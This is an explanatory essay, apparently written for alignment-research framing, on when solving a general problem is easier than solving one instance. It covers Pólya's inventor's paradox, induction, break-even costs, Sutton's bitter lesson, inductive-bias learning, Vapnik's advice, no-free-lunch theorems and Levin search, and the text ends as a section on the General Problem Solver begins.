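# When Solving the General Problem Is Easier Than Solving the Instance, and What That Implies for AI Alignment Research

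## What "easier" means when a problem is solved in general

Someone with a problem to solve can work on just that problem, or can build a method that solves every problem of the same kind and then apply it. Mathematicians face this choice when they decide how broad a theorem to attempt, and programmers face it when they decide whether to fix one file by hand or write a tool to fix any file. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, disagree about the same choice. Some propose to build a general-purpose AI researcher and have it do the alignment research. Others would rather work on alignment directly, or with narrower tools. The general method is sometimes easier to build and sometimes far harder, and the comparison depends a lot on what "easier" means.

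An *instance* is one specific problem, such as putting a particular list of forty names in alphabetical order. A *problem family* is a set of instances that one method might solve, such as sorting any list of names, or any list of things that have an order. A *general solver* is a method or system built to solve all or most instances in a family. Each instance belongs to many families, so "solve the general problem" is an incomplete instruction unless it specifies the family.

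### The inventor's paradox

Solving a whole family of problems also solves each instance in it, so logically an instance cannot be harder than the family. Yet people who are stuck on an instance sometimes solve it by attempting the whole family. The mathematician George Pólya called this the inventor's paradox in *How to Solve It* (1945), writing that "the more ambitious plan may have more chances of success."

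Pólya's example, from solid geometry, is to find a plane that contains a given straight line and halves the volume of a regular octahedron (the eight-faced solid that looks like two square pyramids joined at the base). Working from the faces and edges takes a lot of calculation. Pólya instead replaces the octahedron with any solid that has a centre of symmetry. Every plane through such a centre halves the solid's volume, so the plane through the line and the centre solves the problem for all such solids, including the octahedron. Pólya thought that inventing the general problem was nearly all the work, because it picked out the one property of the octahedron that mattered.

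The gain depends on choosing the right family, and a wider family would not give it. Some plane through the line still halves a solid with no centre of symmetry, because turning a plane 180 degrees about the line swaps its two sides, so the two volumes must be equal at some angle in between. But no simple rule gives that angle, and someone has to calculate it separately for each solid.

A family of problems can also allow methods that don't apply to a single instance. Cook's *Making a problem easier by making it harder* repeats an example from Lawrence Evans's lecture notes on control theory, which is to find the integral of sin(x)/x from zero to infinity. The answer is a single number, but multiplying the integrand by e^(−αx) gives an integral I(α) for every α from zero upwards, with the original at α = 0. Differentiating I(α) with respect to α is easy and gives −1/(1 + α²), so I(α) = C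 − arctan(α) for some constant C. Since I(α) shrinks to zero as α grows, C must be π/2, and so the original integral is π/2.

Cook also recalls being unable to answer a question about a differential equation in a doctoral examination. The adviser asked a more general question, then a still more general one, and Cook saw the solution. The later questions were "logically harder but psychologically easier". In a comment under the post, Cook cautions that the adviser knew the answer, so each broader question was also a hint. Most textbook illustrations of the paradox, including the octahedron, contain similar hints because teachers choose them already knowing the solution, but a person who has to invent the generalisation doesn't get that help.

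Pólya added a condition that partly answers this worry. The ambitious plan has better chances only if it rests on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present", and not on mere pretension. Without such a vision, the plan only makes the problem bigger. For the octahedron, the vision is noticing the centre.

### A stronger claim that is easier to prove

A proof by mathematical induction shows line by line how the paradox works. To prove a statement for every positive whole number n, one proves it for n = 1 (the base case) and then proves that whenever it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1 (the inductive step). The assumption that it holds for k is the induction hypothesis.

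Fakcharoenphol (2022), in *01204211 Discrete Mathematics Lecture 4c*, shows students how induction can fail on a true statement, using the claim that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n. The base case holds, since 1 is less than 2. For the inductive step, assume that the first k terms add up to less than 2. The sum must stay below 2 after adding the next term, 1/(k + 1)², but the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that. For example, the hypothesis allows the first five terms to add up to 1.99, and adding the sixth, 1/36 or about 0.028, would then bring the sum above 2. The true sum of the first five terms is only about 1.46, but the proof can't use that fact because the hypothesis doesn't include it.

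The remedy is to claim more, namely that the sum is *at most 2 − 1/n*. For n = 1 the sum is 1, and 2 − 1/1 is also 1, so the base case holds. Now assume that the first k terms add up to at most 2 − 1/k. With the next term added, the sum is at most

2 − 1/k + 1/(k + 1)².

The inductive step holds if this is at most 2 − 1/(k + 1), which is true when 1/(k + 1)² is at most 1/k − 1/(k + 1). That difference equals 1/(k(k + 1)), which is larger than 1/(k + 1)² because k(k + 1) is smaller than (k + 1)². So the inductive step holds for every k. Since 2 − 1/n is always below 2, the original claim follows.

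The prover now has to prove more but can also assume more. The term 1/k tracks how much room remains below the upper bound, which is the information the first attempt lacked. Cut the Knot's *Inventor's Paradox*, an online collection of such cases, lists this inequality with the remark that "more ambitious" need not mean "more general". The new claim is stronger than the original but covers the same values of n.

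The same trick works when the more ambitious claim does cover a wider family of cases. A textbook chapter, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Induction* (2015), proves that L-shaped tiles of three squares each can cover a courtyard of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ squares, apart from one central square that holds a statue. Induction on that claim fails because cutting the larger courtyard into quarters puts the statue in the corner of one quarter, and the hypothesis covers only statues in the centre. So the chapter proves the claim for a statue on *any* square. One quarter contains the statue, and the proof puts a temporary statue in each of the other three, on the square that touches the middle of the courtyard. The hypothesis now covers all four quarters, and a single L-shaped tile replaces the three temporary statues. The proof also gives a procedure for laying the tiles wherever the statue stands, which makes it a general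 solver in the full sense.

In these cases the difficulty moves to finding the right claim, which can take a long time. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a conjecture about colouring planar graphs (networks that can be drawn without crossing lines), on which mathematicians spent almost twenty years. In 1994 Carsten Thomassen proved it by an induction short enough to fit on a napkin, after finding a clever enough hypothesis. Hetzl and Wong (2017), in *Some observations on the logical foundations of inductive theorem proving*, show that a statement is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, exactly when it follows from some single claim that passes the base case and the inductive step. So such a claim exists for everything provable there, but the original statement may give no clue to what it is. *Progress in Computer-Assisted Inductive Theorem Proving by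 Human-Orientedness and Descente Infinie?* (2009) points out that an inductive proof may need someone to invent new lemmas and notions, whereas a purely deductive proof can always be built from pieces of the theorem itself.

The invented claim also has to be true, and a run of successes is weak evidence that it is. One of Cut the Knot's warning examples is the partitioning of a circle, in which points are marked on a circle and every pair is joined with a straight line. With one, two, three, four and five points, the lines divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Almost everybody concludes that the number keeps doubling, but six points give at most 31. The correct formula for n points is 1 + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. It happens to agree with doubling for the first five values, so a method built on doubling would pass five tests in a row, but it gives a smaller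 number for every larger value. Ten points give at most 256 regions, where doubling predicts 512.

### Discovery, cost and checking

In most of these examples, a solution to the general problem is *easier to discover*, meaning that it takes less insight or less search to find an answer for the whole family than for the single instance. People who recommend general methods often mean something else by "easier", and a general problem can be easier in one sense but not in another.

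A general solver may be *easier to build*, meaning that it takes less labour, money and computing time in total than direct solutions do. Working out the method can be a small part of that total. A programmer may know from the first day how to write a tool and still need months to write it.

Or the general problem may be *easier to specify and check*, meaning that people can state more exactly what a right answer is and confirm more reliably that they have one. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take almost 600 years. A designer can instead state what an adder of any width should do and prove by induction on the width that the design does it. Moore and Wirth (2013), in *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic*, mention the generic n-bit adder as one reason why hardware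 verification needs induction. But such proofs take so much time and money that they expect companies to pay for them only where bugs would cost more, as in processors and security protocols. A general statement can therefore be easier to check but harder to establish. Thomassen's proof, for example, was very hard to discover but is easy to check. A method can also be easy to build but produce answers that nobody knows how to judge.

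### When a general solver repays its cost

Cost is the meaning of "easier" that allows some arithmetic. Let

- B be the cost of building the general solver,
- n the number of instances,
- u the cost of applying the solver to one instance,
- v the cost of checking its answer, and
- s the cost of solving and checking one instance directly.

The direct approach costs ns in total, and the general approach costs B + n(u + v). The general solver wins when

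B + n(u + v) < ns.

Each use of the solver saves s − u − v, so the total savings match the effort of building it after B / (s − u − v) instances. This is the *break-even number*. If u + v is at least as large as s, using the solver saves nothing and there is no break-even number, however little effort the solver took to build.

Suppose a tool for converting old data files takes 300 hours to write. Converting and checking one file by hand takes 8 hours. With the tool, converting a file takes 1 hour and checking the output takes another. The tool therefore saves 6 hours per file and breaks even after 300/6, or 50, files.

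| Files | Hours by hand | Hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 302 |
| 10 | 80 | 320 |
| 50 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 700 |

The same calculation applies to a compiler, such as the one for the 1950s programming language FORTRAN, with programs in place of files.

The break-even number depends heavily on checking time. If checking the tool's output takes 5 hours instead of 1, the saving per file drops to 2 hours and the break-even number triples to 150. If checking takes 7 hours, the tool never saves time, even though it converts a file in an hour. If checking takes 1 hour but one output in four fails and somebody has to convert that file by hand, the average saving falls from 6 hours to 4 and the break-even number rises to 75.

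When there is only one instance, the condition shrinks to B + u + v < s. Building the solver, running it once and checking the result must together take less work than solving the problem directly. In the example, the tool would have to take under 6 hours to write instead of 300. Mathematicians can meet this condition because their B is sometimes tiny. Someone who has seen that only the symmetry matters can replace "an octahedron" with "a solid with a centre of symmetry" in a moment. Elsewhere the condition holds mainly when s is enormous, perhaps because nobody knows a direct method, or when somebody else has already done most of the work of building the solver for other reasons. Alignment may be a problem with only one instance that counts, and if so, repeated use can't justify building a general solver.

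All of this treats the general project as certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p, and that after a failure the builders go back to solving the instances directly. They spend B either way, but they collect the savings only with probability p, so the expected saving is pn(s − u − v). The general project is worth starting when this exceeds B, that is, when

n > B / (p(s − u − v)).

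The break-even number therefore grows in proportion to 1/p. For the conversion tool, it is 50 files if success is certain, 100 if the chance of success is one half, and 500 if it is one in ten. For a single instance, B must be below 3 hours if the chance of success is one half. The formula assumes that the builders can tell when the project has failed and that they still have time to do the work directly. It does not include the harm from wrong answers if they use a faulty solver without noticing.

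## The case for building the general solver first

The mathematician I. J. Good made the most ambitious version of this case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could in turn improve on themselves. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

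In the break-even calculation, n would then be the number of all later inventions, and almost any building effort B would be worthwhile. But the argument includes no estimate of the chance of success, and it gives no reason to think that the machine is easier to build than any particular invention somebody wants now. Good expected the design to require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He also attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

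DeepMind turned a similar idea into a business plan. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis pitched the plan to investors in 2010 as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else," as McDowell (2026) reports from a talk at Stanford. DeepMind worked on games first, but Hassabis explains in his chapter of *Architects of Intelligence* that they were only a training ground for general algorithms that would later work on real problems. However, before finishing step one, the company built AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and gave it away to scientists.

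### The bitter lesson

Good and Hassabis were describing a machine that did not exist, while Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argues from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claims that over 70 years the most effective methods have been general ones that make use of computation, "and by a large margin." He supports this claim with four cases.

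- **Chess.** Most computer-chess researchers tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs. In 1997 a program that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The losing researchers objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play.
- **Go.** Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using knowledge of the game. About 20 years after the chess result, programs that searched at scale and learned by playing against themselves made that effort irrelevant, or worse.
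- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.
- **Computer vision.** Early programs searched images for edges and other features that people had specified. Neural networks that learn their own features perform much better.

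Sutton sees researchers repeatedly build what they know into AI systems, which always helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that search and learning "have just totally won" over methods rich in human knowledge. He recalled that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they use only general principles, and called the knowledge-rich methods strong.

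A general method in this sense can still produce a specialised system. The 1997 chess program ran on special hardware and played only chess. Patel, crediting the philosopher Toby Ord, made a similar point to Sutton about DeepMind's MuZero, a general framework for learning games whose developers had to train a separate player for each one. Sutton answered that the idea has no such limit and that the developers had not aimed for a single agent. He may be right, but the four cases are still better evidence for general methods than for DeepMind's plan to build one intelligence and apply it to everything.

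### Pooling data across tasks

Jonathan Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) gives a precise mathematical form to one reason a more general method can need less work. A learner's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that limits which answers it considers. A learner that considers too many answers needs a huge number of examples to choose between them, but one that considers too few may exclude the right answer. Experts usually set the bias by hand, and Baxter asked whether a learner could work it out from many related tasks.

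One of Baxter's examples is handwriting recognition, where telling each character from all the others is a separate task. Correcting for small rotations and shifts of the image helps with every task, so a learner can use examples of all the characters to learn how to make these corrections.

Baxter's neural network has a shared part and a separate part for each task. The shared part has W adjustable parameters and turns the raw input into k features, which are measurements useful for every task. Each task then has about k parameters of its own, which combine the features into an answer. Examples from any task help to set the shared parameters, but only a task's own examples help to set its own. With n tasks, the number of examples needed *per task* therefore scales roughly as

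k + W/n,

and the total for all n tasks scales as nk + W. The full bound also has constants and a factor that grows as the tolerated error shrinks, so the formula is useful for comparing requirements and not for predicting them.

In the table, W = 1,000,000 and k = 100. The last column gives the total if the features for each task are learned separately from scratch.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Total, pooled | Total, learned separately |
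|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 |
| 10 | 100,100 | 1,001,000 | 10,001,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,100,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 10,001,000,000 |

Learning a thousand tasks together takes only about 10% more examples than learning one. Building the general solver takes W examples and each use takes k more, while the direct approach takes W + k examples per task. The general solver therefore breaks even at W / (W + k − k) = 1 task.

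Pooling data from many tasks can help even someone who cares about only one. Suppose hospitals have only 1,500 records of a rare disease. That is far too few for a learner to diagnose the disease if it trains on those records alone, but enough if it also trains on 999 other diseases that doctors diagnose from the same laboratory tests. Training on all 1,000 diseases takes more examples in total than training on the rare disease alone would, but people can get those examples.

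The break-even number is 1 only if the direct approach also has to learn the features. If an expert can supply good ones, the direct approach's data requirement falls to k and pooling saves nothing. Baxter thinks that experts often can't, and that choosing features is often the hardest part of a machine-learning problem. In many cases, he says, it is "far easier" to choose a loose family of possible features, such as those some neural network could compute, and use the data to select among them. This is another example of Pólya's inventor's paradox, but the difficulty is now in collecting the tasks instead of finding the features.

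Everything depends on the tasks having a representation in common. If the thousand tasks fall into ten groups of 100, and each group needs its own million-parameter features, the requirement rises from 1,100 examples per task to 10,100. If no two tasks share anything, every task needs its own million and pooling gives no benefit. Forcing one set of features onto such tasks is worse still, because the learner may then be unable to represent good solutions, however many examples it sees. (The no-free-lunch theorems make a related point about averages over all possible problems.)

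Baxter also proves that a learner with good shared features needs only about k examples of a *new* task, or 100 here, provided the task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. The guarantee requires on the order of W training tasks, which would be a million, but in practice far fewer can be enough. Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained features with several hundred thousand parameters on 400 Japanese characters, and the features then worked for about 2,600 characters the network had not seen.

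The guarantee also covers only the average error across tasks, not the error on any particular new task. If the average is 1%, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 10% or more.

### Pooling investment

Many people can also share the cost of a general solver. A hand-written rule about pawns helps only chess programs, but a better learning algorithm helps everyone who uses machine learning, and a cheaper chip helps nearly everyone. So more people have a reason to pay for the algorithm or the chip, and a chess researcher can benefit from both without paying for either.

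Trained systems are also easy to copy. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from scratch, whereas a digital system could learn once and then serve as the starting point for the next. He called this "a huge savings" and thought it would matter much more than learning from people. In the break-even formula, somebody incurs B once and later users incur almost none of it.

Sutton's essay relies mainly on the falling price of computation. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton uses the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows about 100-fold in ten years. If expert knowledge gives a specialised program an advantage worth ten times as much computation, a general program will have that much more computation after about five years at this rate. This fits Sutton's remark that the extra computation arrives in slightly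 more time than a typical research project takes.

But the specialised program can run on the new computers too. If it uses them equally well, it keeps its lead indefinitely. Cheaper computation therefore can't explain the bitter lesson unless the built-in knowledge stops the specialised program from making full use of the new computers.

### Dropping details that block progress

Sutton says that building in human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale. A hand-written rule stays the same while the parts of the system that search or learn improve with every increase in computation, so the rule eventually becomes the weakest part. Sutton adds that researchers are slow to remove it because they have already put effort into it, and because working on built-in knowledge leaves them less time to work on search and learning.

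Two of DeepMind's Go programs are the clearest example. AlphaGo was already better than any human player, and Patel noted that its successor AlphaZero would beat it every time. Sutton replied that AlphaZero was an improvement because it used no human knowledge and learned only from experience. Removing the human knowledge made the program both more general and stronger.

Sutton would go much further. The essay recommends building in only "meta-methods", meaning methods that can discover the structure of the world. Hu (2026), in *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*, reports a July 2026 speech in which Sutton said an agent should discover even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics for itself, treating them as details of one particular world. A design with so little built in could be short. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton imagined a core of "something like five pages of code", according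 to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

Pólya could prove which details of the octahedron problem were safe to ignore, but AI researchers have no such proof for the details they drop. In Sutton's own vision example, the networks that replaced hand-designed edge detectors still used convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution builds in the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Researchers kept this knowledge and discarded some of what else they knew about images, and they needed experiments to find out what to keep.

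### Do language models fit the lesson?

Sutton doubts that large language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, are the bitter lesson's greatest success, as many people claim. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation but said that they also build in a lot of human knowledge. The supply of human text is limited. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge losing to a more general one.

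In 2026 Sutton described the models as both an example and a counterexample, and told the MIT audience that people would "just have to see" whether something supersedes them. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton called them an amazing scientific breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Sutton's main complaint there was that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stop changing once people start to use it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time.

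Patel replied that developers don't have to choose, because they can start with a model trained on human text and then let it learn from experience. By 2025, models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that nothing in principle rules out starting with human knowledge, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into that approach. He thought mathematics was closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the physical world behaves.

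Part of this disagreement is about what counts as built-in knowledge. The chess researchers had to decide which facts about chess mattered and write them down. Nobody does that for the text a language model trains on, so the method can absorb far more knowledge than any team could write into a program. By that standard, language models fit the 2019 essay well, and Sutton objects to a different limit, the amount of text people have produced. Nobody has yet shown that Sutton's alternative can do better. Sutton said at MIT that it needs reliable continual learning, which the field has wanted for 40 years and still lacks, and that this is the main reason there are no large-scale examples.

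### Does the lesson select its successes?

Sutton picked the four cases in 2019, when everyone already knew which side had won. Anyone could make general methods look good by listing only the fields where they succeeded. Sutton did not include continual learning, a general method he has championed that has not yet worked at scale.

Evidence that Sutton did not choose can help answer this, and the Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* describes two such studies. One examined 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and found "strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. The other compared ways of improving actor-critic algorithms, a type of reinforcement learning, and found that general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The second study is the better test because it compares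 the two approaches directly. The first is weaker because conference papers mostly show what researchers chose to work on, and failed projects seldom get published.

Language is a better answer because most of the relevant history came after the essay. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language had always been a holdout for symbolic methods, which rely on rules and concepts that people write down, and that the success of neural networks there was "totally unanticipated". The pattern from games, speech and vision thus held in language too, sooner than even Sutton had expected.

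These replies support a claim about which approach wins in the end. Someone deciding whether to fund a general solver also needs to know how likely that project is to succeed, and how soon, and can't learn either from a list of winners. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so a team with a deadline might be right to use it even if the lesson is true. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years."

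Other critics accept the direction of Sutton's argument but doubt that scale is enough. An essay from Econlib draws on a 2026 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, which shows that users tend to run into a model's errors in the gaps where they most need help. The essay argues that scaling improves the models but leaves their errors hard to predict, so businesses still have to pay for human oversight and for testing in their own field. In the break-even formula, such a general solver could become very cheap to apply while v, the cost of checking its answers, stayed high.

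## The case for solving only the problem at hand

A general solver has to handle many cases that may never come up, and handling them can take more data, time or money than solving the one problem that matters. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning from data, advises anyone with limited information to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step" (*The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, 1999).

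A fixed set of observations may be enough to answer a narrow question but not a broad one. Someone who answers the broad question first and then derives the narrow answer from it carries any errors in the broad answer into the narrow one. Baxter's bound favours the general method only because the learner also gets data from other tasks, and often there are no other tasks to learn from.

### Drawing a boundary without modelling the data

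Suppose a laboratory wants to sort tissue samples into healthy and diseased, using n measurements of each sample. It could estimate the full probability distribution of each group, meaning how often each combination of measurements occurs, and then assign each new sample to the group it fits better. It could also use those distributions for many other purposes, such as identifying unusual samples. Or the laboratory could look only for a boundary between the groups and ignore how the samples are distributed on either side.

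Vapnik works through the case where each group follows a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to n measurements. Describing one group takes n averages, plus n(n + 1)/2 numbers for how the measurements vary, singly and in pairs. The total is n(n + 3)/2. When n is 100, that is 5,150 numbers per group, or 10,300 for both. The ideal boundary between the groups is a curved surface with 5,150 coefficients, while a flat boundary has about 100.

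Most of the saving here comes from settling for a flat boundary, which is ideal only if both groups vary in the same way. With few samples, the flat boundary still tends to do better than the curved one, because the formula for the curved boundary uses the inverses of the two tables of variation, and small errors in a table can become large errors in its inverse. Vapnik says the curved boundary "seldom succeeds in practice" when there are many measurements. Estimating a distribution without the bell-curve assumption is even harder, because tiny changes in the data can produce large changes in the estimate.

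Even a boundary may be more general than necessary, because it classifies every possible sample, while the laboratory may need answers only for the samples in its freezer. Vapnik's *Problems of Empirical Inference Science* gives an example from a 2001 competition to predict which molecules would bind to a target. Entrants had 1,909 molecules to learn from, 42 of them binders, and 634 to classify. A method that learned a general rule scored 74.5%, and one that classified only those 634 molecules scored 82.3%. But the second method also used the 634 unlabelled molecules in learning, and binders were about eleven times as common among them as in the training data. Some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than the narrower aim.

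Results on handwriting are better evidence. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* compares methods for reading digits from US postal codes. A single neural network for all digits misread 5.1% of them, and refinements that kept one predictor for everything reduced this to 3.95%. Fitting a separate predictor around each new digit, mainly from the training examples most like it, reduced the error to 3.3%, compared with about 2.5% for people.

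### When the broader model learns faster

Statisticians call a classifier *generative* if it models the full distribution of the data and *discriminative* if it learns the boundary between classes directly. By about 2000, most researchers agreed with Vapnik that discriminative classifiers were almost always better. Ng and Jordan tested this belief in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2002) by comparing a matched pair of classifiers, one of each kind.

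The generative method, naive Bayes, records how often each feature occurs in each class. It treats the features as independent within a class and combines their frequencies to find the more probable class. The discriminative method, logistic regression, adjusts one weight per feature to fit the labels directly. Both separate the classes with a flat boundary and differ only in how they choose it.

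With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it approaches the best flat boundary, while naive Bayes approaches the boundary implied by its independence assumption. But logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n, the number of features, whereas naive Bayes can get close to its own final error with a number that grows only as the logarithm of n.

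The logarithm appears because every example of a class helps to estimate all n of that class's frequencies at once. After m examples of each class, the chance that a particular frequency is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). There are 2n frequencies, so the chance that any of them is wrong by that much is at most 4n·e^(−2ε²m). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

m = ln(4n/δ) / (2ε²).

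Getting every frequency to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 450 examples of each class for 100 features and about 680 for 10,000 features. A hundred times as many features thus requires only about half as many examples again. (Accurate frequencies give accurate classifications only if few cases lie close to the boundary. Ng and Jordan show that this holds, for instance, when the features really are independent and a fixed share of them carry information about the class.)

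On 15 standard datasets, naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. In a few cases, mostly on small datasets, logistic regression never caught up.

This is a problem for Vapnik's advice, which was meant for people with little data. Naive Bayes can model the whole distribution from few examples because its independence assumption makes that problem artificially simple. If the model also has to learn how every pair of features varies together, as in Vapnik's example, the advantage disappears, because the estimates break down with fewer than about n examples. So a general problem can be easier to learn than a specific one if a crude version of the general problem is good enough.

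The pattern is less consistent in modern networks. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the networks behind language models, from scratch on nine text-classification datasets. Among 12-layer networks, two generative designs did better on small samples but lost their lead as the data grew. Among one-layer networks, only the discriminative design kept improving with more data. On the full datasets, the most accurate 12-layer network was one that learned to fill in missing words, which is close to a generative method, so the discriminative design did not win even with the most data. Large language models, whose main training comes before anyone gives them a task, look like a much bigger exception to Vapnik's principle.

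### The no-free-lunch theorems

Vapnik's principle allows for general solvers where data are plentiful, but the no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule them out even there. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers algorithms that look for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. It proves that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, an algorithm that always moves towards better options does no better, on that average, than one that always moves towards worse ones.

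An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or doesn't, so there are eight possible arrangements. An algorithm may open two boxes. Whichever boxes it chooses, the first holds a prize in four arrangements, and the second holds one in two of the remaining four. So every algorithm finds a prize in six of the eight arrangements. Using the contents of the first box to choose the second doesn't help, because they give no information about the other boxes.

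The theorem assumes a finite number of options and possible values. It counts only how many different options an algorithm tries, not how long it spends computing. Its most important assumption is that every possible problem is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. The boxes meet this condition, but planning delivery routes does not, because two routes that differ by a single swap usually have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths would destroy that similarity. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problem families people work on are unlikely to meet the condition.

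Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, go further and identify low complexity as a property that real problems share. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all possible datasets are about as complex as they can be, and fewer than one in 500 can be compressed by even ten bits. Real datasets can be compressed a great deal, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of simplicity.

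In one experiment, image-recognition networks trained on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, with the numbers laid out as if they were pixels. The networks still learned to classify the data well, although the "pictures" had no spatial structure. In another experiment, untrained GPT-2 language models with random weights produced simple sequences far more often than complicated ones.

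Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already denied that the theorems recommend treating all problems as equally likely. But Wolpert also pointed out that knowing the real distribution is uneven is not enough to choose an algorithm, because the algorithm's assumptions have to match the particular way it is uneven. Without some assumption about the problems, even cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, has no advantage over choosing the method that does worst. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) makes the related point that anyone who replaces the uniform distribution with another has to justify the new one, though the uniform distribution needs justification too.

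Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence of a match, which is enough to keep the theorems from ruling out a widely useful learner. But their experiments don't show that the general learner beats one designed for the task. An image network that predicts airline delays well may still do worse than a method built for tables, and someone who cares only about airline delays would then have no reason to use the network.

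### A universal solver that nobody can afford to run

If real problems tend to have simple solutions, a general solver could search through programs, favouring short ones. Leonid Levin described such a method in 1973. It works on any problem whose answers a computer can check, such as finding a factor of a large number.

Levin search runs all possible programs in parallel, checks their outputs and stops at the first correct answer. Each program is a string of bits, and a program of L bits gets a fraction 2^(−L) of the computing time. These fractions add up to at most 1 because the programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another.

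Suppose a toy language has only four programs, and the problem is to find a factor of 8,051, which is 83 × 97. Each attempt, including the check, counts as one step.

| Program | Code | Share of time | Steps needed if run alone | Steps needed within the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 2 every time | 0 | 1/2 | never succeeds | never succeeds |
| Try 2, 3, 4 and so on | 10 | 1/4 | 82 | 328 |
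| Fermat's method | 110 | 1/8 | 1 | 8 |
| Try 8,050, 8,049 and so on | 111 | 1/8 | 7,954 | 63,632 |

Fermat's method looks for a square that exceeds the number being factored by another square. Here 90² is 8,100, which exceeds 8,051 by 49, or 7², so the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. The search therefore succeeds within 8 steps, without advance information about which program was good. Ordinary trial division would have needed 82 steps.

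If some program of L bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin search solves it in at most 2^L × t steps. This holds for every program, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The factor 2^L depends only on the program's length, so it stays the same however large the number to be factored. Levin search is optimal in the sense that no method for any checkable problem can beat it by more than a constant factor.

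The problem is the constant, which is 8 for a three-bit program but roughly 10³⁰ for a 100-bit one, which holds about as much information as 12 typed characters. A computer that runs a billion steps a second would need 40 trillion years to run the first step of such a program. Goldblum and colleagues cite a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that takes only 280 characters of code as evidence that good solutions can be short. At eight bits per character, that code is 2,240 bits long, so its constant has 675 digits.

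They also calculate that 20,000 held-out examples are enough to choose safely among 100 million models, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so a simple solution can need little data to recognise and still take far too long to find by blind search.

In the break-even formula, the work needed to build Levin search (B) is tiny, since a programmer could write it in an afternoon, but the work needed for each use (u) is enormous. It never breaks even on anything a person could solve directly. Marcus Hutter later designed a universal algorithm that takes only about five times as long as the best program, but it must first search through mathematical proofs, which adds a fixed amount of time that is just as impractical.

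### The General Problem Solver

A practical general solver needs a way to avoid trying every possibility. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), that used a method they took from how people reason aloud about puzzles.

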